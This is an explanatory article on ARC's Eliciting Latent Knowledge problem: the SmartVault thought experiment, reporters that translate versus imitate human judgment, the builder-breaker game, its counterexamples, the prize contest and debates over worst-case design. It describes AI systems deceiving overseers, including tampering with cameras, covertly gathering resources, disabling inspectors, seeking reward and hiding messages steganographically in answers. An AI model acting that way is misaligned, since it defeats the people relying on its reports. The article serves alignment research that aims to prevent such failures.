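# Direct translator or human simulator: ARC's Eliciting Latent Knowledge problem and its builder-breaker method

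## Will a trained reporter translate the model's knowledge or imitate human judgment?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts that people cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave it its standard form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which they wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Paul Christiano, who had earlier run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, introduced ARC in April 2021 in *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021). He described it as a nonprofit for research on intent alignment, which aims to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. On his own page, he now describes ARC's work as the "white-box" analysis of neural networks, which examines their inner workings as well as their outputs.

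People commonly train a model to answer questions by supplying or grading answers, which works as long as they know the right ones. When they don't, the model could get good grades either by reporting what it has worked out about the world or by saying whatever the graders would conclude from the evidence they have. ARC calls the first kind of model a *direct translator* and the second a *human simulator*. Its researchers looked for a training method that reliably produces a direct translator. They did this on paper, proposing strategies and then describing cases in which each would fail.

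### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond from thieves. It has so many sensors and moving parts that no person could operate it well, so an AI does. The core of the AI is a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate the predicted footage, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure picks the action sequence whose footage should rate best.

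People can rate a plan's footage without understanding the plan, but they are rating only what the footage shows. A plan may let a thief swap the diamond for a replica, or feed the camera a false picture, and still produce footage of a diamond on its pedestal. This can happen without any hostile intent from the AI. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), a lay explanation of the problem, describes a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The raters approve of the footage, so training pushes the AI towards plans that help thieves tape photographs to lenses.

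Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install more cameras but would not rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat any given set of sensors. A human inspector who visits the vault is just another sensor, since in the worst case AI systems would incapacitate the inspector and write the inspection report themselves. ARC also objects to a situation in which the owners must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. This second objection applies even for readers who don't need a method that works in the worst case, to whom the first matters less. Refusing to build AI systems capable of such sophisticated plans would also remove the danger, but ARC worries that these systems may prove very effective and that someone may then deploy them despite the risks.

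ARC would rather ask the AI. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show after a thief has tampered with it. The picture no longer depends on what happens in the room, so the predictor's internal computation must somehow have registered the tampering to get the footage right. In this sense, the predictor "knows" about it. A truthful "no" to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would let people reject the plan without learning how the theft worked. But an honest answer can reflect only what the predictor understands, so if a trick fools the predictor too, the answer will be wrong, and ELK does not guarantee otherwise.

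### Training on scenes that people can judge

The *reporter* is the part of the model that answers questions. ARC pictures the predictor working in two stages, first inferring what is happening and then rendering it as video. The reporter is a second output attached to the first stage, so it can use everything the predictor has inferred.

People have to supply the reporter's training answers, but they cannot reliably label the scenes that matter most. The baseline strategy therefore trains the reporter on easy scenes, in which a weak AI runs the vault, its plans are simple enough to follow on video, and any tampering it attempts is obvious. People answer questions about these scenes with confidence, and the reporter learns to match their answers. Its designers hope that it will stay truthful once a much stronger AI is running the vault.

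There is some reason to hope that training will produce a direct translator. The predictor has already worked out what is happening in the scene, and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer. Christiano had described a plan that relies on this earlier in 2021, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. His impression from seven years of conversations was that a large fraction of the machine learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect some strategy to produce this kind of honest generalisation. He thought many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the entire project.

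A reporter that fits the training answers could in principle give any answer outside the training data. For example, it might answer correctly except in 2022, when it outputs "banana". ARC assumes that ordinary training techniques, which tend to favour simpler rules, would exclude such reporters. The human simulator is harder to exclude because it follows a sensible rule.

### Two reporters with the same score

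To compare the two reporters, ARC assumes that the predictor and the people each model the world with a *Bayes net*, a graph in which each node is a variable, such as the voltage on a wire or the location of a diamond, and each arrow marks a dependence of one variable on another. Each node has probabilities for its values given the values of the nodes that point to it, and together these determine a joint probability distribution over all the variables. Inference means setting the observed nodes to their observed values and computing the probabilities of the rest. ARC doesn't believe real networks are this tidy, but it thinks they probably reason in something like this way some of the time, and that a method that fails in the simple case deserves little trust in a messy one.

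The predictor sets the nodes for the actions and the first part of the video, infers the rest, and reads off the second part of the video. The human labellers see the actions and both parts of the video, infer the remaining nodes of their own net, and answer from the nodes the question is about.

The two nets can contain different variables. In ARC's example, the human net has a node for the location of the diamond, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net instead has a node for each position (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that position. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond abroad and left the camera showing a false picture, and someone asks where the diamond is.

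The direct translator loops over the predictor's inferred contents of all those positions, finds the diamond, and checks which human category its coordinates fall under. The coordinates are far away, so it sets the human node to "out of the country" and answers accordingly, regardless of what the footage looks like.

The human simulator takes only the first part of the video, the actions, and the predicted second part from the predictor. It then runs the human's inference on them to work out what a person who watched this footage would believe. The footage shows a diamond on a pedestal, so this inference sets the human node to "inside the SmartVault". The simulator gives that as its answer, even though the predictor's own net places the diamond in another country.

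Both reporters fill in the human's nodes, the translator with what a person *should* believe and the simulator with what a person *would* believe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, published in 2022, illustrated the difference with two worlds that produce identical footage. In the first, the diamond is safe. In the second, a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. The simulator must say in both worlds that the diamond is on its pedestal, because its answer depends only on the observations. The translator can say that the diamond is there in the first world and gone in the second.

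Christiano had already put the two into symbols in 2021, in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Let ω be the observations, s a possible history of the world in the human's model, P the probabilities that the human gives to such histories, and O(s) what one would observe if s were true. Primes mark the same items in the AI's model, and c is a map from the AI's histories to the human's. For a question q, the answers are:

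- Human simulator: Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))
- Direct translator: Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The simulator's formula doesn't use the map c. It gets from the AI's model to the human's only through the observations, which loses information. Christiano compares a real cat in a room with a hacked camera that shows a cat. The map c sends the first to "real cat" and the second to "hacked camera", while the route through the footage sends both to "real cat".

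In the training scenes the footage is not misleading, so both reporters give the same answers. The following numbers are invented for a case where each reporter does its own job perfectly and the predictor detects all the tampering.

| Scenes (invented numbers) | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training scenes, every label correct | matches 1,000 labels | matches 1,000 labels |
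| 1,000 training scenes, 10 labels wrong because tricks fooled the labellers | matches 990 labels | matches 1,000 labels |
| 100 later scenes with invisible tampering | flags 100 | flags none |

Both reporters score the same if every label is correct, but if ten labels are wrong, the simulator scores higher because the translator loses a point for each correct answer that contradicts a label. The hundred later scenes, where the difference matters, don't affect the scores because nobody could have labelled them. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, also from 2021, Christiano concluded that if people keep collecting data, sometimes make mistakes and do nothing clever about them, training will eventually converge on the model that predicts human answers, however strongly it favoured honesty at the start.

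Only systematic mistakes by labellers favour the simulator. It can learn to reproduce the errors of a labeller who reliably falls for a certain trick, but not those of one who occasionally presses the wrong key. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, had focused mainly on systematic errors in his earlier discussion of the problem. Christiano and colleagues largely set them aside, reasoning that the baseline can fail even on perfect data and that a method with some built-in preference for the translator would survive a few errors.

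How few errors the labels can contain depends on how much data the method needs. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, the method can tolerate any error rate significantly below 1 in 10,000. If it takes a billion examples, the rate must be around one in a billion. By the same arithmetic, ten mistakes in the thousand invented scenes would be too many. ARC considers even the strictest of these rates potentially achievable. It suggests penalising an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than some alternative, training an AI critic to point out how the labellers might have gone wrong, and rechecking the few labels that influence the reporter most. These ideas are reasonable, but ARC offered no experiments showing that they bring error rates anywhere near that low.

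### What counts as knowing

ARC has no formal definition of what it means for a model to know something, so it uses a set of signs that together make a case clear. The question is about something definite in the world, and the right answer is very different from the wrong one. The thing has observable effects that people roughly understand, and the model can use the relevant words as people do. Some feature of the model's computation tracks the thing, and this improves the model's predictions. All of these signs are present if a predictor forecasts footage of a convincing fake because its plan puts a fake on the pedestal, then reports that the diamond never moved.

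Such a list is enough to reject a training strategy if the strategy's failures are as blatant as this one, but not to certify that a strategy works. Christiano and colleagues maintain that every approach they know of fails this blatantly. They concede that until someone solves the problem, humans have to judge what the model really knew.

Partly for this reason, ARC limits itself to what it calls *narrow* elicitation, which covers questions that already mean something to people and whose answers would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what had happened. A thief stealing the diamond and leaving a fake is a fair test case, but someone replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is not, because it is unclear what to call the result.

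Two stranger cases show which answers ARC would accept from a narrow reporter. In the first, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain have influenced a neuron. People expect no explanation of such a choice beyond chance, so ARC would accept "it was random" from the reporter. In the second, Alice asks Bob for the capital of France. He says "Paris", but the word came from a machine that has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts. People would normally explain his answer by saying that he learned it in school, but that explanation is false here, so a narrow reporter must not give it.

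ARC thinks that narrow answers may suffice for safety, because people who can tell that they are alive, well and free to think can leave the hard questions about what they want to their wiser future selves. The difficulty is manipulation that nobody can recognise even afterwards. In ARC's example, a brilliant marketer picks out a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote his time to making paperclips. Narrow elicitation would not flag the advertisement. ARC hopes to handle such cases separately by checking whether the viewer would have reached the same conclusion in most of the other futures that looked equally good to him beforehand. It calls this check a best guess and leaves formalising it to later work, so the claim that narrow answers suffice depends on a second unsolved problem.

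### Earlier versions of the idea

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) described the problem before it had its current name. It began with a model that predicts what a person called Alice will say next. The model may represent Alice's thoughts in detail because doing so improves its predictions, but people can only check those predictions against what she says. Christiano called facts such as "what Alice is thinking" inaccessible.

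*My research methodology* (2021) describes the same set-up as the SmartVault, but without a vault. A model predicts camera observations, people rate the predicted video, and a search looks for plans that people will like. Christiano describes a larger failure than a diamond theft, in which the search finds a plan that covertly gathers resources and uses them to create a convincing fiction for the cameras.

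The two reporters appeared earlier under other names. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* contrasts an "intended policy", which answers honestly, with an "instrumental policy", which answers in whatever way will score well. The instrumental policy is the broader idea, since it covers gaming any scoring rule, and it imitates human answers when those answers set the score. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* gives the example of a model that predicts someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow. When asked, the honest version reports this, while the other gives the answer it predicts the labellers would give, even if someone has deceived them.

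That post also gave a reason, apart from label errors, why training might favour the imitator. A system that understands the world well already contains a model of people, so it needs little more to predict what they would say. Translation needs a large set of rules linking the system's internal concepts to human language. Christiano supposed that the shared model of the world takes a trillion bits to specify, predicting human answers another 1,000, and translating honestly another 10,000. In that case, training that favours shorter descriptions would produce the imitator.

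This explanation assumes that the AI already has a model of people for the reporter to reuse. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* drops that assumption. If the AI's concepts are far enough from human ones, building a model of human reasoning from scratch might still be easier for the reporter than specifying the map c. The ARC report adopted this version as the more general one and credited researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had studied the mapping problem long before under the name "ontology identification". *ARC's first technical report*, the post announcing the report, also describes learning to map between the two models as the core difficulty. Christiano found it very plausible in the abstract that the map would be harder to specify than the imitation, but said that the argument felt shaky and that someone should test it by working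 through specific examples.

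## How the builder-breaker game works and what it ruled out

ARC tests training strategies against specific, usually imaginary, examples in a game with two roles. A *builder* proposes a way to train the reporter, and a *breaker* looks for a situation in which that training could produce a bad one. One researcher can play both. Christiano and colleagues divide a round into five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
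2. The breaker proposes a test case, which specifies how the predictor and the people each model the world.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the scenario is implausible, for instance by asking for more detail and finding a contradiction in it.

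If the builder wins the argument, the breaker needs another test case; otherwise, the builder needs another strategy. The breaker defeated the strategy of training on easy scenes with a test case in which the predictor and the human had different Bayes nets and the bad reporter was the human simulator. ARC hopes the game will end either with a strategy that works on paper and is ready for experiments, or with a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of.

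To win, the breaker must show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. A model understands the question if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies the wording. If the model can make these predictions, the SmartVault's convincing fake meets all three conditions.

The breaker doesn't have to show that a failure is likely. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* claims only that its failures are possible, and puts the burden on the builder to show that they are not. In one, tiny machines replace everything in the room with fakes so convincing that if someone breaks an egg, the machines make the cracking sound and produce a yolk. The builder cannot dismiss this as far-fetched, but could win by showing that people would notice something suspicious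 while the AI was building the machines. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on the method, warns against reading such cases as forecasts. A breaker who says that an AI might seize control of its own reward signal means that the training feedback doesn't rule this out. The breaker may have no view on whether it will happen.

Most counterexamples are informal. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who only outlines a proof because others could fill in the steps. The breaker must be able to add detail on request, and if a vague counterexample proves hard to make specific, ARC takes it as a sign that it has trusted its intuitions too far. The builder may be vague too, and often starts with a broad idea, such as labelling only the scenes people feel sure about. The breaker then tries to defeat every version of the idea at once, and the builder adds detail only if the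 breaker has trouble doing this.

### Better labels

The baseline fails because its labels record only what people believe after watching the footage. If ARC could get correct labels for scenes that would fool a viewer, training would penalize the human simulator for its wrong answers about them. Christiano and colleagues tried three ways of getting such labels.

One strategy is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing happened. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this scene wrong. But people can still understand the operator's trick, so the breaker proposes a reporter that reasons with the human model far more thoroughly than any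 observer and checks all hundred weaknesses. It misses the trick only when the predictor does, and then the direct translator is also wrong. The two reporters therefore give the same answers on the training scenes. They give different answers later, if the AI exploits a fact about transistors that is missing from the human model altogether.

The builder can respond by using AI assistants to improve human understanding. Proposals for this include debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, which breaks hard questions into parts that people can check. All of them may have problems, but ARC assumes for the sake of argument that they work. The breaker replies that this approach may take too much computation. ARC wants a *competitive* method, one that needs only a little more computation than training the unsafe system. The predictor acquired its knowledge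 by gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters to reduce its errors, and learning this way may take much less computation than anything resembling science. ARC's example is a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train. If so, a competitive method will reach its computation limit while the predictor still knows things that people and their assistants don't, and a reporter that simulates these better-informed people will miss any tampering that relies on those things.

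The remaining proposal, *imitative generalisation*, has people adopt the best-predicting model themselves. It searches over changes to the human Bayes net for the one that lets people, with AI help, make the best predictions. The builder hopes this change would add facts about transistors and leave the "diamond" and "robber" nodes unchanged. The breaker answers that the best net may contain no such nodes, in which case people who adopted it could predict the footage but could not label anything else.

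ARC calls this gap between the AI's concepts and human ones an *ontology mismatch*. The textbook example is an AI that models the world as atoms while people think in solid objects, which ARC considers useful but not very likely. ARC also imagines an AI that forecasts social change from principles that don't refer to any individual's beliefs. It worries most about a messier mismatch, in which the AI's concepts are neither more nor less detailed than ours and people may not recognise them as concepts. It points to large language models, in which researchers could recognise some of the internal computations but could not recognise many others.

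People could still study the unfamiliar net. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the source code of our universe from the aliens who run it. Working out which parts of the code correspond to tables and people might take a few years, far less time than discovering the code from scratch, and the right answer might be obvious once found. But ARC wanted a procedure for recognising the right correspondence in any net, and didn't have one. Without it, a search for a reporter that matches people's labels could again find the simulator. ARC was very unsure how much of ELK's remaining difficulty this problem accounts for, and thought it could be 50% or 5%.

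Other people suggested showing the labellers readings from extra sensors that the predictor was never asked to predict. The breaker answers with a simulator that predicts those readings too and then gives the conclusion a person would draw from the full set. Others suggested having an AI design an experiment to expose tampering, but the AI might instead stage new tampering and expose that. The experiment is informative only if exposing real tampering takes fewer steps than staging and exposing new tampering. The Alignment Research Center describes a case in which 10*N* + 100 steps of tampering take *N* steps to undo, so 200 steps of tampering take 10 to reveal. By the same formula, 2,100 steps would take 200 to reveal, which is longer than it takes to stage a small tampering from scratch, so the most extensive tampering would look the most like no tampering at all.

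### Penalties on the reporter

After these failures ARC suspected that better data alone would not solve ELK. It turned to *regularisers*, penalties that depend on how a reporter computes its answers as well as on the answers themselves. Training then minimises

L(r) + λR(r)

where L(r) is the reporter's loss on the training questions, R(r) is the penalty and λ is a positive number that sets its weight. Training prefers the translator T to the simulator S if L(T) + λR(T) is less than L(S) + λR(S). When both answer every training question equally well, the losses cancel and only the penalties remain, so the reporter with the smaller penalty wins however small λ is. If label errors give the simulator a lower loss, the translator can still win, but only if λ times its advantage on the penalty exceeds its disadvantage on the questions.

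The builder therefore needs a penalty that is always lower for the translator. One candidate is complexity, because the simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, including how its parts interact, while the translator only has to specify how each human concept shows up in the predictor. The breaker replies that the simulator's complexity is fixed by the human model, while the translator's can grow with the predictor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing the simulator takes a million units and describing the translator takes one unit for every thousand nodes in the predictor. If the predictor has a hundred million nodes, the translator takes 100,000 units and gets the lower penalty. But the breaker can choose a predictor with ten billion nodes, for which the translator takes ten million units and gets the higher penalty. Training a separate reporter for each type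 of question doesn't help, because translating even one human concept could be more complex than simulating the human.

Christiano and colleagues give an example of this in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. Their predictor tracks every cell, but the people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and think in terms of objects that move, flicker or decay. The translator must store the pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its description grows in proportion to the object's size. The simulator stores how the objects behave, and ARC assumes that this description grows more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the translator is therefore more complex than the simulator. The example depends on ARC's assumption, but a counterexample in this game only has to be possible.

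#### Computation time

A penalty on computation time could favour the translator, because the simulator has to reason through much of the human model to answer even a simple question, while the translator might look the answer up. But in a predictor with 10 trillion nodes, looking up an answer may mean combining a great many of them. Unlike with the complexity penalty, the builder can reply that a simulator trying its best at hard reasoning needs more time as the problems get harder, while the translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done.

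The breaker has to claim that the simulator never needs such hard reasoning to answer the training questions. Some questions, such as what an encrypted message says, are certainly too hard for the simulator, but the translator may be unable to answer them either, in which case they give it no advantage. ARC thought this counterexample was weaker than the earlier ones and wrote that it "offers much more hope" to the builder. ARC could not rule out a cleverly designed set of questions on which translation would be reliably faster, and left the search for one to later work.

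#### Downstream variables

The predictor computes its picture of the world before it renders the video, so the video is the most downstream part of its computation. The simulator needs the video, but the translator can read variables computed earlier. ARC's penalty counts all the computation needed to produce the variables a reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation. If it left out the reporter's own computation, a reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the raw inputs and redoing the predictor's work.

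Suppose a robber steals the diamond and puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft. The simulator must wait until the predictor has also predicted whether the screen will rip in view of the camera, because that affects what people believe.

The breaker finds a case in which the order is reversed. A competent robber first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training scenes, training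 may favour it, and the reporter will then answer "yes" even when the robber takes the diamond.

This reporter is not a pure simulator, since it may translate whenever the shortcut doesn't settle the question. ARC reasoned that if people knew all the shortcuts that help in training, they could train a translator to work alongside those shortcuts and then remove them. People won't know the shortcuts in advance, so ARC suggested using imitative generalisation to find them. It put the chance of improving the penalties enough for this below 50%.

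#### Reporters that fit only one predictor

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether nodes 38 and 187 have the same value, which would give gibberish in a predictor where those nodes meant something else. The simulator reads only the video, so it works with many predictors. ARC considered penalising reporters for this versatility.

A simulator can avoid the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor, checking any predictor it is given against that description, and answering nonsense if they don't match. This adds little complexity if the description is short. The breaker's earlier moves required a large predictor, but a large predictor can still have a short description, as when a few physical laws govern a vast number of atoms. The weak point in this argument is that the predictor must also represent how those atoms are likely to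 be arranged, including the ones that make up people, which may make its description longer. ARC doubted that this would save the penalty but said that the question was not completely settled.

#### Consistency checks

A simulator answers one scene at a time, so its answers across many scenes may be inconsistent. Suppose the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a thief and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond looks safe. Some innocuous feature of its plan, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, raises the chance of tampering to 49%. The predictor accounts for this, but people still think the chance is 1%. When the plan has this feature, the diamond will look safe about half the time, and people will have no good explanation for why.

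| Scenes with the suspicious memory access | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator reports | 49% | 1% | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |
| Human simulator reports | 25% | 25% | under 1% | about 6% |

The simulator uses the predictor's footage and the human's explanations. A person who sees footage of a safe diamond thinks that tampering and a successful defence are equally likely, and that either alone would explain the footage. Across many scenes, the simulator therefore reports that the two almost never happen together. A penalty on such suspicious correlations would count against the simulator.

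The breaker proposes a reporter that starts with the simulator's answers and adjusts them to remove the correlations. To do this, the reporter has to find where people's expectations are wrong, and running the full predictor many times would take a lot of computation. The breaker supposes that a middle-sized model can find these errors instead. If the human model has size *N*, the middle-sized one might have size 2*N* and the predictor 10<sup>12</sup>*N*, so the reporter could run the middle-sized model many times and still do less work than the translator. The counterexample works only if such a cheating strategy exists and is quick, and ARC called its general argument for both "very far from watertight". ARC thought that some consistency check might well give translation a large computational advantage.

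### The 2022 prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had listed. A winning strategy had to make the breaker add something new to the test case, but it didn't have to solve ELK.

By then the list described a single hard case that combined the features used against earlier strategies. In this case, the predictor is much larger than the human model but has a shorter description, translation is complex and slow, and simulation is easy. The predictor can sometimes predict what people will believe before it has determined what is true. Some tampering looks innocent throughout, and no later action will reveal it. Contestants could also win by arguing that some of these features were impossible or could not occur together,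 which would have undermined the breaker's practice of combining them.

*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No proposal won the $50,000 that ARC had offered for a sufficiently promising new idea. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, but it found that most explored approaches it had already considered. It published counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the submissions.

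The most common winning idea was to reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI. For example, the second AI might use the reporter's answers to work out the predictor's internal state, and the reporter would get a higher reward if the answers helped. A translator's answers carry information about that state in a simple form, while a simulator's reveal only what the footage suggests. The obvious way for a reporter to cheat is steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. It could encode unrelated information in its phrasing, or in arbitrary answers to questions where people don't know the truth. ARC thought a reporter could almost always do this, so proposals vulnerable to it received only an honourable mention.

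The prizewinners blocked these hidden messages by removing variations in wording and requiring answers to agree with one another. The breaker then had the reporter hide its message in the choice of a whole consistent story. Many stories fit the footage, so the reporter can use the details it leaves open as a code, even what is happening on the far side of the moon. Asking only relevant questions would exclude that example, but if tampering is possible, the footage also leaves open whether it happened, and that is relevant. ARC conceded that encoding messages this way might not always be practical and that its counterexample made a substantial new pessimistic assumption, which is why these proposals won prizes.

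Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous, so that small changes in the world produce small changes in its answers. In a series of ten thefts, for example, the robber raises a fake screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames and leaves no trace in the footage. The translator reports the diamond missing all ten times, while the simulator reports it missing the first nine times and then suddenly reports it safe.

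To use this difference in training, ARC needs a measure of how much the world has changed, and the natural choice is the change in the predictor's internal state. But the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely alters the text but describes a very different world. The translator's answers would then have to change sharply in response to a small change in the predictor's state, and the simulator's might change more smoothly. Asking the predictor to learn a smoother representation didn't solve the problem either, because the world itself can change abruptly. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later. ARC found no definition of continuity that reliably favoured the translator.

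Another group of winners proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors, and penalising only the changes from one reporter to the next. If the first reporter is a translator, updating it should incur a smaller penalty than replacing it with a simulator. ARC noted the resemblance to a common view among machine learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because it needs only small updates to do so. The breaker responds with a predictor that acquires a fundamentally new way of modelling the world, as when a Game of Life predictor that has tracked cells starts to track moving objects. Even if the predictor relies on the new method only slightly at first, the translator must learn to translate all of it at once. Adding a simulator for that part may incur a smaller penalty, which would leave a reporter that translates some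 of the predictor's knowledge and imitates human answers about the rest.

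## Arguments for and against designing for the worst case

How much we can learn about ELK from ARC's list of failures depends on whether it makes sense to reject a strategy for a single plausible failure, however unlikely.

### Why ARC chose the standard

Most techniques for preventing an AI from deceiving people depend on facts about neural networks, such as what they learn, how they generalise and how they change as they get larger. Researchers can measure these facts in current models, but the findings may not hold for later ones. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works for AI of roughly human ability may fail soon after AI passes that level, before anyone has a replacement. For example, a method that relies on people detecting the AI's deception stops working once the AI can deceive them successfully. The failure may be hard to study beforehand because current models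 are too weak to produce it, and fast progress would leave little time between the first warning and the danger.

ARC thinks a method that works whatever the model learns might also be easier to find. Researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one and run an experiment. They can also study small artificial cases where it is clear what the model is computing, since a method meant to work in every case must work in those too.

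*My research methodology* adds an intuition about which failures are avoidable. Suppose that unzipping a malicious file makes a computer log every keystroke and send the log to a stranger. Christiano thinks a programmer should be able to rule this out whatever the facts about compression are, and he feels the same about an AI that strategically deceives its makers. But he sees no reason why anyone should be able to design a bridge that stands in the worst case. A commenter objected that deception is the default result of optimising for almost any goal, so calling it a strange failure is misleading. Christiano reworded the passage but kept the view, because insecure software is also the default in some sense and programmers can still avoid it. ARC has no proof that a worst-case method exists, so its case for worst-case design depends heavily on this intuition.

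### How likely Christiano thought success was

In 2021, Christiano put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. For ELK, he gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. His co-authors had different views.

He based the higher figure on what he called a soup of optimistic intuitions. The project had looked much harder to him ten years earlier. Problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science tend to end in either a solution or a clear picture of why there isn't one, and he thought worst-case alignment was more like those problems than the messy practical problem is. Modern machine learning also uses simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working at larger scales. But he admitted that worst-case alignment is stated much less precisely than most theoretical problems,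 and he listed feasibility among his biggest concerns about the method.

Even in the best case, he expected theory to be a small part of the work. He expected it to produce convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure, but not a proof of safety. Researchers would then have to build the method, collect its data and measure whatever the theory left open. For example, the theory might show that an aligned system costs only a bounded amount more than an unaligned one, but researchers would need experiments to find out whether it costs 1.01 times as much or 101 times. He thought investment in applied work would eventually exceed investment in theory by orders of magnitude. He also thought there was a good chance, perhaps 50%, that no big theoretical insights were coming, so he wanted both kinds of work to proceed in parallel.

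### The comparison with cryptography

Computer scientists routinely design for the worst case, but they usually mean something exact, such as a particular graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. ARC's worst cases are stories about the world, which nobody can specify completely. Christiano concedes that traditional theorists therefore have better-grounded intuitions about what counts as a hard case. He replies that cryptography also began informally. Early cryptographers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, which gradually became formal definitions of security.

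Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, said this comparison had made him more pessimistic and asked why it hadn't done the same for Christiano. Practical systems with a security proof can still be open to attack, because the proof's assumptions leave something out. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe such attacks in advance, and that the systems stay vulnerable mainly because people don't care enough about security to fix them. He also doubted how far the comparison holds, since alignment seems to be more about not creating an adversary in the first place. He said that studying cases where experts' analyses had failed in subtle ways might change his mind.

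The history of cryptography shows that informal failure stories can lead to a rigorous field. It is weaker evidence that ARC's stories will do the same because, as Christiano acknowledges, most areas of theoretical computer science pass through this informal stage quickly. He suggests that alignment has taken longer partly because so few people work on it in this way.

### Does the game discard good methods?

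Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, complained that the builder-breaker game makes people assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring a tiny and contorted part of the space of solutions. They may then reject a simple method without finding out whether it works.

Turner's example is an AI that first learns by predicting and imitating data, and then gets rewards for approaching a diamond but not other objects. The breaker points out that these rewards are also consistent with an AI that understands its training process and wants only the reward. Turner conjectured that the AI would not be modelling its own training in detail when the rewards began. The early updates might therefore strengthen its attraction to diamonds, and later training might then do little to create a desire for reward. He wasn't certain of this, but argued that researchers should investigate which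 training conditions lead an AI to model its feedback. They could identify the concepts that influence the AI's decisions before the rewards start, and watch which of them the rewards strengthen.

Turner also distinguished between choosing a method to use tomorrow and deciding which methods to study. Researchers who must use a method tomorrow have to act on their present uncertainty. When they are deciding what to study, they can still reduce that uncertainty, so a possible failure is a reason to run an experiment before deciding whether to turn to other methods.

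Abram Demski, who wrote *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, replied that the builder is free to make Turner's argument. If the breaker exposes a testable assumption, the builder can respond by testing it. The builder can also defend a probabilistic claim, such as that a method will probably work. Demski suspected that Turner had noticed players' bad habit of treating counterexamples as decisive and forgetting to return to the ideas they set aside. Turner agreed that he was criticising the game as he had seen people play it.

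They still disagreed about what experiments can show. Demski doubted that results from today's models would carry over to far more capable ones. He thought a large enough network might contain the beginnings of both the wanted and the unwanted motive before training, so training would have to favour the right one specifically. Turner expected the simple features that form early to shape what the network learns later. Demski's view depended heavily on this point. He said a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded AIs that model their training would basically solve the problem of deceptive AI for him.

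Demski's defence suits a game with looser rules than ARC's. Under ARC's rules, the builder cannot win by showing that a failure is improbable. The kind of experiment Turner proposed would usually show only that a failure is rare under certain conditions, so it would seldom win the builder a round. Turner's complaint therefore applies to ARC's rules as well as to how people follow them. His optimism about the example now looks weaker, since Christiano wrote in 2026 that evidence from the past few years had made reward-seeking AI look more likely.

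### When a failure story is good enough

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, supported the method but asked how Christiano decides when a failure story is compelling enough to justify abandoning an algorithm. His example was iterated amplification. Critics had objected early on that people who know only one of two languages would struggle to translate between them, however they divided the task. Christiano kept working on amplification anyway, and Shah wanted to know what had later changed his mind.

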